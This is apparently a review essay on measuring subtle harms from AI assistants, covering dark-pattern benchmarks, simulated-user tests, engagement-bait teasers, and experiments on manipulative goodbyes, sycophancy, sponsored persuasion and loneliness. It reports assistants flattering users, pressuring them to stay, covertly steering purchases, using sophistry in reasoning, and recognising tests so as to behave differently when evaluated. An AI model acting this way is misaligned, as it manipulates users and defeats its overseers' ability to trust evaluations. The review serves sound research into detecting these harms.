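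Kran and colleagues report an average of 48%, based on GPT-4o's judgments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judging the same answers by the same rules, gave 32%. Three people labelled 1,680 of the answers so that the researchers could see which judge was closer to human opinion. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was at least 0.90 with every judge for harmful generation, but only 0.42 to 0.56 for sneaking and 0.44 to 0.49 for brand bias.

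When a fault is rare, percent agreement can be high even though kappa is low. Gemini agreed with the human labels for sycophancy 89% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.27. A judge that never found any sycophancy would have agreed with the labels about as often.

Kran and colleagues don't report how often people marked answers as failures, but their agreement figures allow an estimate. People seem to have marked about 35%, which is close to Claude's average and well below GPT-4o's. They apparently found sneaking in about half of the relevant answers, compared with 79% for GPT-4o, and found brand bias about half as often as GPT-4o did. The 48% figure is therefore probably too high, judged against the human ratings the researchers used as their standard.

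The judges agreed more about which models were worse. All three gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest average (16%, 25% and 30%) and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B the highest (44–45%, 54% and 61%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was itself one of the judges, but the judges from Google and OpenAI also gave it the lowest average. Gemini judged its own family's brand bias more leniently than the other judges did, which is some sign of favouritism.

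Models often differed more within a single category than in their overall averages. GPT-4o labeled 64% of GPT-4's answers and 1% of Mistral 7B's as showing brand bias, and it labeled 97% of Llama 3 70B's answers to retention prompts as attempts to befriend the user. Developers have since replaced all 14 models, so these rates describe products that few people still use.

DarkBench also leaves out most of what made Amazon's cancellation process a dark pattern. Kran and colleagues excluded obstructed cancellation, hidden costs and preselected options because they regarded these as features of an app, not of the text a model writes. That distinction is less clear when an assistant handles cancellations itself.

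### The same model, half the failures

*DarkBench+*, which Liu, Jing and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in early 2026, covers nearly 40 models. These include Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all four of which have newer successors. The researchers wrote 2,088 prompts in Chinese and translated them into English. A majority vote of three judge models decided each case. The researchers kept DarkBench's six categories and added others, including "asymmetry abuse", in which a model exploits a user's admitted ignorance to steer them towards a choice that benefits someone else.

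The average failure rate was 28.2% in Chinese and 28.9% in English, compared with 48% in DarkBench. Llama 3 70B appears in both benchmarks. Its failure rate in English fell from 61% to 30%, and its rate for anthropomorphisation fell from 60% to zero, although its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) have not changed since Meta released them in 2024. Differences in the prompts, categories and judges must therefore explain most of the gap between the benchmarks, so their rates can't be read as a trend in how assistants behave, even where the categories have the same names.

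The treatment of refusals also affects comparisons within DarkBench+. When a model's safety policy led it to refuse a prompt, Liu and colleagues excluded that prompt from the model's score. Two models that each give 20 harmful answers to 100 prompts can therefore have different failure rates. If the first refuses 50 of the other prompts and the second refuses none, the first model's rate is 40% and the second's is 20%.

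Some models' failure rates differed by language. DeepSeek-V3 failed in 30% of cases in Chinese and 37% in English, while Claude Opus 4 failed in 18% in Chinese and 12% in English. A company that tests only in English could therefore miss faults that affect people who use its assistant in other languages.

Liu and colleagues also tested ten reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They looked for "credibility hijacking", where the displayed reasoning makes an answer seem more authoritative than it is, and "sophistry", where the reasoning deliberately uses fallacies or one-sided evidence. Each occurred at an average rate of about 27%. The models differed widely, with GLM-Z1-32B at 55–60% for credibility hijacking and Hunyuan-T1 at 4–7%. The figures for sophistry are hard to interpret, because a judge who finds a fallacy in a chain of thought can't tell whether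 the model used it deliberately. Turning reasoning on changed the results for the other categories by only a few points.

### Simulated users who argue back

Each conversation in DarkBench consists of one prompt and one answer, so it doesn't test how an assistant responds when a user insists. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) has a model play the user instead. It tests ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

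The researchers took 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Positive metrics describe what a good assistant does, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and negative metrics describe what it avoids, such as excessive flattery. A language model wrote three scenarios for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version, so each tested model had six conversations per metric. There were 48,540 conversations across all the models.

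Each simulated user has a persona, a reason for seeking help and a hidden aim of making the assistant fail. Each scenario also contains "anchors", things the user must attempt at particular turns. In one example, a learner asks the assistant to choose between a design course and a programming course for her. She presses for a direct answer, and at the third turn she might mention that enrolment closes soon. Claude Sonnet 5 played every user. Before writing each message, it made a private plan based on the assistant's last reply. Software then added casual capitalisation and typing errors to the message. Conversations lasted at most six exchanges.

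The anchors make the conversations easier to compare. When the researchers reran the same scenarios, the objectives the user had pursued differed between runs in 6% of comparisons with anchors and 19% without them. Ten of the team's own experts rated a sample of the conversations. They thought 81% of the simulated users were at least somewhat realistic and 71% put significant or extreme pressure on the assistant.

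GPT-5.6 Luna judged the finished conversations and was also one of the ten models tested. It came second on both kinds of metric, behind Terra, a related model. These rankings don't prove bias, but a second judge from another company would have been a useful check.

On average the models showed 68.7% of the desirable behaviours and avoided 53.1% of the undesirable ones. Their scores varied much less on the positive metrics (59% to 75%) than on the negative ones (30% to 68%).

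The ten models did worst on some of the behaviours most relevant to small, diffuse harm. They avoided pet names and endearments in 13% of the conversations that tested for them. They avoided inviting the user to come back or keep talking in only one of 60 conversations (1.7%), with six conversations per model.

Some of the finer comparisons are based on very few conversations. For instance, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that models claimed personal thoughts or feelings about the user 10 percentage points more often with teenagers than with adults. Each age group had 30 conversations for that metric, so the difference is three conversations.

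A judge should read more than the last reply, which can look balanced even when the assistant gave overconfident advice earlier. In one transcript, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help him weigh a safe but stagnant job against an offer in another city. Terra began with questions about money, career and how easily he could reverse the decision. The user grew impatient and demanded a definite answer, and Terra told him to turn the offer down. When he challenged this, Terra admitted it had been too certain and returned to the trade-offs.

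### Why not a single score?

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues prefer to describe each model by its strengths and weaknesses. GLM-5.2, for example, came ninth of ten on positive metrics overall but first on a benchmark of support for creative work. Overall scores also depend on which benchmarks are included. Terra leads Luna on positive metrics by 75.1% to 74.9%, but falls behind if one of two large benchmarks is left out. The researchers argue that any overall ranking reflects someone's view of which behaviours matter most.

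Their public website nevertheless gives each model an overall grade, in the style of a nutrition label. Luna gets a B- for a score of 0.71, and Claude Sonnet 5 gets a C+ for 0.69. Many visitors will probably read only the overall grade.

The more serious limit is that nobody has shown that the scores predict what happens to people. The researchers state that ImpactBench measures proxies, and that passing a test of support for users' agency doesn't show that a model makes anyone more independent. Six exchanges also can't reproduce how people slowly become dependent or lose a skill.

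### Simulations that last for months

Simulations can also run over many sessions with an assistant that remembers earlier ones. The field is young, and most of its tests measure memory or competence.

In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a simulator generates the histories of invented users over a week, a month or a quarter. The longest histories average 1,991 sessions of about 16 turns each. The simulator records every fact a user adds, changes or withdraws, so the researchers can check what an assistant should remember. But the benchmark tests only recall, so an assistant that remembered a user's insecurities perfectly and exploited them would still get full marks. The users are also unusually active, with about 22 sessions a day.

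*Momento* (2026) describes simulated users who change their goals and preferences between sessions, and drop tasks and come back to them later. An assistant passes a task if it calls the right tools in the right order, leaves the database in the right state and satisfies the request. An assistant that flattered the user or sold her something unnecessary could still pass.

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of mental health support, comes closest to testing for slow harm. Its personas are based on real users' long-term chat logs. The simulated user builds up a history of everyday conversations with an assistant that has memory, then has a mental health crisis. The researchers check whether the assistant's support keeps up with the user's recovery and whether it leaves out something it should have offered. Such omissions are easy to miss in a single transcript because nothing in the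 reply looks wrong.

A simulated user can distort a comparison between assistants. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the same simulator completed 63% of its tasks correctly with an assistant that reported only success or failure, and 93% with one that repeated the details of each attempt. The repetition served as a memory for the simulator, which otherwise lost track of what it had tried. When the researchers gave the simulator its own record of past attempts, the assistant's style made much less difference. A test of padding could therefore favor the padded assistant, because repetition that wastes a person's time might help a simulator that lacks such a record.

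### The teasers of March 2026

The limits of testing a model on its own became clear in March 2026, about a year after OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update. ChatGPT users began to complain that it ended its answers with teasers to get them to ask another question. Someone who asked how to rake a yard might get an adequate answer followed by a hint that there was something more worth knowing. Any useful tip should have been in the answer already. Each teaser caused little more than a moment's irritation or one more message, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users.

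On 16 March, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model, that "reduces teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI had released the model two weeks earlier to improve tone and conversational flow, and had said that problems in these areas don't always show up in benchmarks.

A researcher about to join Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, looked for the cause in a post titled *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. The researcher asked GPT-5 models the question about raking 450 times without a system prompt, and none of the answers contained bait. Nor did any of the 864 answers that eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave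 to a varied set of ordinary questions.

The researcher concluded from the two clean tests and the timing that a change to ChatGPT's system prompt had probably caused the teasers. Complaints about several models seemed to start within days of each other, and the problem seemed to disappear from all of them at once. The researcher could still produce a teaser on the ChatGPT website on 16 March but not on 17 March. Retraining several models would normally take longer than editing one shared set of instructions.

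This is a reasonable inference, but the evidence is thin. The dates come largely from social media posts, where one complaint prompts other people to notice the same thing, so the researcher called this part speculative. OpenAI's note describes a model update and does not mention a system prompt, although a company might describe a change of instructions that way too. The website may also have used a different version of the model from the one available to developers, and it adds things the test lacked, such as memory and earlier messages.

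Training and the system prompt could both have contributed. The researcher raises the possibility that training gave the models a tendency towards teasers that appeared only under certain instructions. To separate the two causes, someone would have to run both the old and new models under both the old and new instructions. If the teasers depended on the instructions and not on the model, the system prompt would be the cause. OpenAI could run this test in an afternoon, but outsiders don't have the old instructions or the old model.

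The two zeros are also weaker evidence than they seem. By the rule of three, 450 clean runs put the failure rate below about 0.7%, but only for one question about raking. In the larger test, only 126 of the 864 answers came from GPT-5.3-Chat, the model closest to ChatGPT's default. GPT-5-mini, which judged these answers, flagged three as bait, but the researcher reread those three and decided they were not. The post doesn't mention whether the researcher also reread any answers that GPT-5-mini had passed.

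The result differs from ImpactBench's, in which models invited further conversation 98% of the time, also mostly without a system prompt, but the two tests counted different things. The raking test looked for cliffhangers, while ImpactBench counted any invitation to keep talking, and its users were trying hard to provoke a failure. In the raking researcher's larger test, GPT-5.4 mini offered to do extra work in 71% of its answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 6%. None of those offers counted as bait, so whether an assistant is found to bait its users depends a great deal on how the tester defines bait.

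A test of the bare model did not reproduce the teasers that people saw in the product, whatever their cause. A product combines a model with instructions, memory, an interface and sometimes adverts, and any of these can introduce a fault or remove one. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they tested models rather than complete products, as do Archiwaranguprok and colleagues. To learn what users experience, testers have to use the product itself, with both new accounts and accounts that have a history.

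A scripted test doesn't need to be large. A tester could ask ChatGPT the same 200 everyday questions every week and count how many answers end in a teaser. If a change caused 5% of answers to end in one, the next batch would contain about ten.

### Friendliness and other disputed failures

User retention had the highest failure rate of any category in *DarkBench+*, and the original DarkBench's rule for judging it is the easiest to dispute. In a typical prompt, a user who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to asks for encouraging words. Kran and colleagues say they are concerned about chatbots fostering friendship, especially where this misrepresents what the chatbot is, but the rule they gave the judges omits that qualification. A kind reply that makes no false claim could therefore count as a dark pattern, and an assistant could improve its score by being cold to lonely people.

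Some of the flagged replies do deserve attention. When a user asked to talk every day, Llama 3 70B said it would be delighted, while Claude 3 Opus thanked the user but said it could not commit to an ongoing relationship. Llama's reply might still do more good than harm, depending on whether the user goes on to see less of other people, which no rule about the text can determine. ImpactBench's narrower metrics are an improvement because a warm assistant can still do well on them. They penalise an assistant for professing love or encouraging a teenager to keep secrets from her parents, and separately reward it for encouraging human relationships.

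Critics also object that the prompts invite the failure. DarkBench uses prompts written to elicit dark patterns, so a rate of 48% does not mean that users meet a dark pattern in half their conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues give the same warning about their own failure rates. To estimate how often a fault occurs in ordinary use, a researcher would need to know how common each kind of request is. If one conversation in 200 resembled the retention prompts and the assistant failed in 77% of those, the fault would occur in about 0.4% of all conversations. Usually only the company has the data for this calculation. Provocative prompts are still useful for comparing models under the same pressure and for showing that a fault is possible.

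Judge error is partly a technical problem. A majority vote among several judges, as in *DarkBench+*, reduces the influence of any one outlying model, though it doesn't help when all the judges share a bad rule. Researchers can also use a sample of human labels to correct the measured rates. But when several outside experts judged the same conversations on four of ImpactBench's metrics, pairs of experts agreed in only 44% to 73% of cases, depending on the metric. They agreed least on whether an assistant had properly supported a student's learning. The automated judge matched the majority of experts 83% of the time. Where experts can't agree on what counts as a failure, testers need a clearer rule, because a more accurate judge won't help.

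The experts also had doubts about the tests. They thought the example conversations tested the intended behaviour in 20 of 33 assessments, and were unsure in ten. All ten models failed every conversation on one set of negative metrics, about assistants that intrude on a user's planning. The researchers want to recheck the rule and the judgements before blaming the models.

### When the model recognises the test

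A test can also give a misleadingly high score to a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues point out that AI companies and independent researchers have noted that models increasingly detect tests.

Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It added that readers should consider what it had found about the model's awareness of evaluations. The report uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded.

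Many scripted prompts are easy to recognise as tests, since few real users ask a chatbot to rate its own empathy and then press it on whether the Earth is flat. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tried to make their simulated users less obvious and searched the transcripts for leaked instructions, but they could not tell how often the models detected the simulation. They add that detection could bias the results in either direction, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or may produce the misbehaviour that the test seems designed to elicit.

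Whether a model can recognize a test probably matters less for some small harms than for dramatic ones. A model that recognizes a test can refuse to help with a weapon, because the right answer is obvious. If testers send ordinary questions about raking or tax forms and measure the length of the replies, little in the prompts reveals that length is being measured. Recognition matters more for flattery and emotional manipulation, because prompts meant to provoke them tend to reveal their purpose.

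To find out whether scripted tests underestimate a harm, developers can compare how a model behaves in them with how it behaves in real use. In one such approach, reported in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment on its staff's traffic from Codex, its coding agent. Requests that people made for their own purposes are harder for a model to tell apart from real use than requests written by a tester. If a model flatters users in 2% of scripted conversations and 6% of comparable real ones, the scripted test is missing most of the flattery, whether because the model recognised the test or because the testers wrote the wrong prompts.

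## Experiments on a single conversation

Scripted tests can show how often an assistant flatters people or pleads with them to stay, but not whether that behavior affects what people do. To test this, researchers randomly assign people to versions of an assistant that differ in one feature and compare how they act afterward.

### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, so the app can detect when they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat logs, and more often in longer conversations.

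The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six companion apps, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure in 374 of 1,000 replies to the goodbye, or 37%. The rate ranged from 14% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The companies may not have planned these replies, since on Character.ai, for example, users write the characters.

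In the main experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot the researchers had built, then said goodbye. The chatbot answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 other people each read one of these exchanges and imagined they were using the app.

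| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (described in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begging the user to stay | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

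The paper's headline figure, a gain in engagement of up to 14 times, appears to refer to the number of messages, which was close to zero to begin with. The most effective reply, the "one more thing" hook, increased the time people spent about sixfold, or by 82 seconds. Part of that increase may be due to the neutral reply used for comparison, which wished people a peaceful day and gave them nothing to answer.

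Participants also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity helped explain why the hook worked. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry people wrote a quick protest and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect. These findings are weaker evidence than the comparison between replies, because the researchers assigned the replies at random but not the feelings. But a second experiment with 1,160 people supports the idea that the hook works through curiosity. After a 15-minute chat, the hook raised average curiosity from 52 to 68 points out of 100 and left enjoyment at about 57.

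The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them the participant said again that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were polite about it. One person whose arm the chatbot had "grabbed" offered to talk again after eight that evening. Most of these people evidently still wanted to leave when they kept talking.

Begging and arm-grabbing made people much more inclined to quit the app, but the hook did not, although readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that watched for complaints and cancellations might remove the begging and arm-grabbing but keep the hook, which wastes the most time. The hook closely resembles the teasers that ChatGPT users complained about in March 2026. However, an intention to quit an imaginary app only roughly predicts whether people would delete a real one.

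### Flattery after a quarrel

The extra minute after a goodbye is visible in a log, but flattery may affect what people do after they close the app. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments to measure this, with 2,405 people in the United States.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an assistant for eight turns. Half got an assistant that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other half got one that disapproved. Afterwards, those with the endorsing assistant rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

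The other two experiments used dilemmas from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being the narrator and read a single reply. The effects were larger, at 2.04 and 1.53 points for feeling in the right and 1.45 and 1.03 points for willingness to make amends. People's views of an imaginary quarrel are probably easier to change than their views of a real one.

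Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of letters after a disapproving reply and 50% after a flattering one. Writing a letter is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, but Cheng and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and participants did not have to send the letters.

Participants rated replies from the assistant that flattered them 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to consult it again. This is direct evidence that flattery increases users' ratings and repeat visits. Participants often called the flattering assistant "objective", "fair" or "honest", so many apparently didn't recognise the flattery.

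Labelling the source did not help either. In one of the Reddit experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the AI less and rated its reply lower, but it swayed them just as much. A warm, human-like tone also did not change how far in the right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may matter more than the label or the tone.

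The experiments are hard to interpret mainly because each compared an assistant that endorsed the user with one that disapproved, with no neutral version. The half-point drop in willingness to make amends could mean that flattery made people more stubborn, that criticism made them more conciliatory, or both. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply but found that people often took it as approval.

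It is also unclear who was right in the real conflicts. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked about ambiguous and fairly minor disputes. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and an assistant that told them so would have given good advice. The Reddit dilemmas partly avoid this problem because many readers had already agreed on a verdict.

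### Recommendations that someone paid for

A shopping assistant can influence a shopper's choice without flattering them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books each person saw. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

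| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22% of people with the persuading assistant said they noticed any bias, as did 15% of those with the assistant that hid its aim. Most of those who noticed bias could name a sponsored book, so scores were low mainly because most participants noticed no bias.

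The assistants rarely lied. They wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book than about its rivals, and often added caveats about the rivals or described them flatly. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant used these tactics more. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. A reviewer who read only one book's description would usually find nothing wrong with it, and would have to compare it with the others to see the bias.

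Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are not enough to protect shoppers. The labels and warning lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, but the margin of error is about 7 points, so they may have had no effect or lowered sponsored choices by as much as 12 points. The comparison is also not fully randomized, because the researchers tested the labelled version on new participants about two weeks after the unlabelled one.

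Steering people's choices doesn't necessarily harm them. After choosing, each person could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, as *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) also notes. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistants had genuinely convinced people. But with about 400 people per group, the test would probably miss a five-point drop. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping theirs fell by about five points in the three groups with a persuading assistant and by about one point in the search group.

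Random sponsorship also made shoppers unlikely to lose out, because the promoted books were on average as good as the rest. A real company would more likely promote whatever earned it the most. If it steered people towards books that cost a dollar more and were no better, raising the share who chose them from 22% to 61% would cost shoppers an average of 39 cents per purchase. Few shoppers would notice, but the total for ten million purchases would be $3.9 million.

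Assistants can now complete the purchase as well. In November 2026 OpenAI launched a payment service for ChatGPT's agents, initially for US Pro subscribers (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). According to OpenAI's release notes (*Nota Keluaran*, 2026), the user reviews the seller, items, total and card before approving each payment with a face or fingerprint scan. This guards against payments the user never agreed to, but it would do little about the steering in the book experiment, where people picked the sponsored book themselves and would presumably have approved the payment.

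### Do people resist once someone points it out?

Users can easily forget a label shown at the start of a conversation by the time the assistant tries to persuade them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning at the right moment works better, using a cartoon dog beside the chat window. When a separate model classified a message as a dark pattern, the dog barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the user to think again.

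The 150 participants, in five groups of 30, planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with an assistant based on GPT-4o. The assistant had hidden instructions to use a dark pattern in ten of the 28 turns. For example, it described one hotel warmly and another in a single flat sentence, although the first had lower ratings and cost more. After each of these ten turns, participants chose whether to follow the suggestion. They could also flag any message they found manipulative.

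| Help that participants received | Followed the steering | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings that they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warnings produced a statistically significant drop. Among people who received them, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of people without help. The overall drop of 18 points has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true benefit could be modest or very large. The warnings that required a reply seem to have worked less well, but the difference between the two kinds could easily be due to chance.

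The warnings changed people's choices without making them more likely to report manipulation. Overall, 80% of participants flagged nothing, and those with dismissable warnings flagged about as many messages as those without help. In the book experiment, labels roughly doubled the detection score but had little measurable effect on choices. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Werner and others in which people who correctly identified the steering still often chose the promoted option. A survey that asks users whether an assistant manipulated them is therefore a poor way to measure whether it changed their decisions.

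However, noticing manipulation may help against some tactics. In its summary of the farewell research, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that people were less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity when they perceived an intent to manipulate.

The Watchdog experiment has two gaps that matter for its main result. Every group used an assistant that tried to steer them, so we don't know how many participants would have accepted the same suggestions from a neutral one. Someone who followed a sensible travel tip that came with a compliment might have followed it without the compliment. The dog also gave about four false alarms per person in the group with dismissable warnings, which may have made people wary of all suggestions, including good ones. The tasks included some harmless choices, so comparing how often each group accepted those would help distinguish better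 judgement from general distrust.

### Beyond the first conversation

These experiments can detect only fairly strong influences. The "one more thing" hook had an effect on time of about d = 1, which is fifty times the effect of the invented assistant that wastes two minutes a week. An experiment with a few hundred people per group would almost certainly miss an effect as small as that assistant's.

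A strong effect in one conversation may also fade with repetition. If a companion app used the hook once a day and delayed a user by 82 seconds each time, the user would lose more than eight hours a year. The loss would be only 27 minutes if the delay shrank by 5% a day. An experiment with one goodbye cannot distinguish these cases. De Freitas and colleagues found that the hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, but that is weak evidence of how well it would work after a hundred goodbyes.

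Protection may also fade. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people learned to tune out repeated warnings. Within a week, users might also tune out a dog that barks at every compliment.

Flattery could instead build up, because people who like a flattering assistant may consult it more often and so hear more flattery. Cheng and colleagues measured only whether people intended to use the assistant again, though another trial of sycophancy followed users for three weeks. Salvi and colleagues think repeated shopping with an assistant could increase people's trust or make them sceptical.

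Other people may also correct an assistant's influence before it does much harm. The participants who discussed a quarrel rated their willingness to apologise right after the chat, before a friend could tell them they were being unfair or the other person could give their side. The book buyers had agreed not to look up the books online, so they could not check the assistant's descriptions against reviews. In ordinary life both groups would have more chances to change their minds, unless they had come to rely on the assistant instead of asking anyone else.

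## Studies that follow the same users for weeks or months

Researchers have to measure the same people more than once to find out whether an assistant's influence fades or builds up. In a longitudinal trial, they randomly assign people to different assistants, or to none, and survey them over several weeks. In a panel study, they survey people at intervals about their own use of assistants, without assigning any. Trials are better at establishing causes, but most so far have lasted a month or less.

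### Heavy users are lonelier

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best-known trials, run by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. The trial had nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They registered their main questions in advance and paid each person $100 for finishing, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

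The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

In an earlier version of the abstract, the researchers reported that voice chatbots seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though this advantage shrank with heavy use. They also reported that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence. The current abstract omits these findings. Both versions describe the same experiment, so the change must come from how the researchers analysed or interpreted the data. The two registered questions already require 16 comparisons across four outcomes, so one or two significant results could easily be due to chance. Anyone who cites this trial as evidence that voice chatbots ease loneliness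 is probably relying on the old abstract.

The null result has limits too. Each of the three modes had about 327 users, enough to detect a difference of about d = 0.22 between two modes, but not one half that size. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been less lonely without one.

Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the link with heavy use is not evidence that it caused harm. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone. A hundred participants are going through a breakup, use it for 20 minutes a day and score 3 on a four-point loneliness scale. Nine hundred others use it for 5 minutes a day and score 2. The heavy users are a point lonelier because of their breakups. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start of the study wouldn't remove this difference if the breakups happened in the second week.

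A panel study can at least show which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Daniel Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected later.

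Folk and Dunn's results would look like evidence that chatbots make people lonely if they had asked only the single question, and that lonely people turn to chatbots if they had used only the broader measure. They think both may be true, but they call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Knowing which change came first doesn't show what caused what either, since a failing marriage might lead someone to start talking to a chatbot in March and to report feeling isolated in June.

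The review *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), published on an app company's website, describes another panel study, which surveyed 1,200 Chinese college students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt supported by chatbots were less lonely at the next survey, but also more anxious about dealing with people, which predicted more loneliness. The benefit appeared only among students who already had strong support from other people.

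### Telling people to start or stop

Researchers can randomise how much people use assistants by telling some to use them more, or less. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation with an AI tool of their choice every day for 28 days. A control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reported for Fortune that the trial had 12,365 participants, half of them in each group.

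By the end of the month, the people with the daily task were lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant, so a company that asked users to rate each chat would have seen nothing wrong.

*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), a plan the researchers published before the trial, laid out competing predictions. Daily conversations about personal matters might help people work through their problems or keep them ruminating, and might strengthen their relationships or replace them. The results fit the pessimistic prediction in both cases. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong rumination and leave a person slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody.

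The effects could still be small. In their plan, Fréget and colleagues expected to recruit 10,000 people, lose a fifth of them and be able to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. That is about an eighth of a point on the ten-point life satisfaction scale, if the standard deviation is two points. The abstract reports harmful effects in every category of outcome but doesn't give their sizes, and a trial this large can detect a consistent pattern of very slight changes.

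The trial's main estimate is an intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of telling people to converse on everyone who received the instruction, including those who ignored it. Some members of the control group also talked to chatbots about personal matters, which dilutes the comparison further. Suppose the instructed group did so on 18 days and the control group on 4. The instruction would have added 14 days, half of the intended 28, so a difference of 0.06 standard deviations between the groups would imply about 0.12 for the full 28 days. The trial's registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), shows that both groups counted these days themselves and that the researchers never saw the conversations, so any estimate of compliance depends on participants' memory and honesty.

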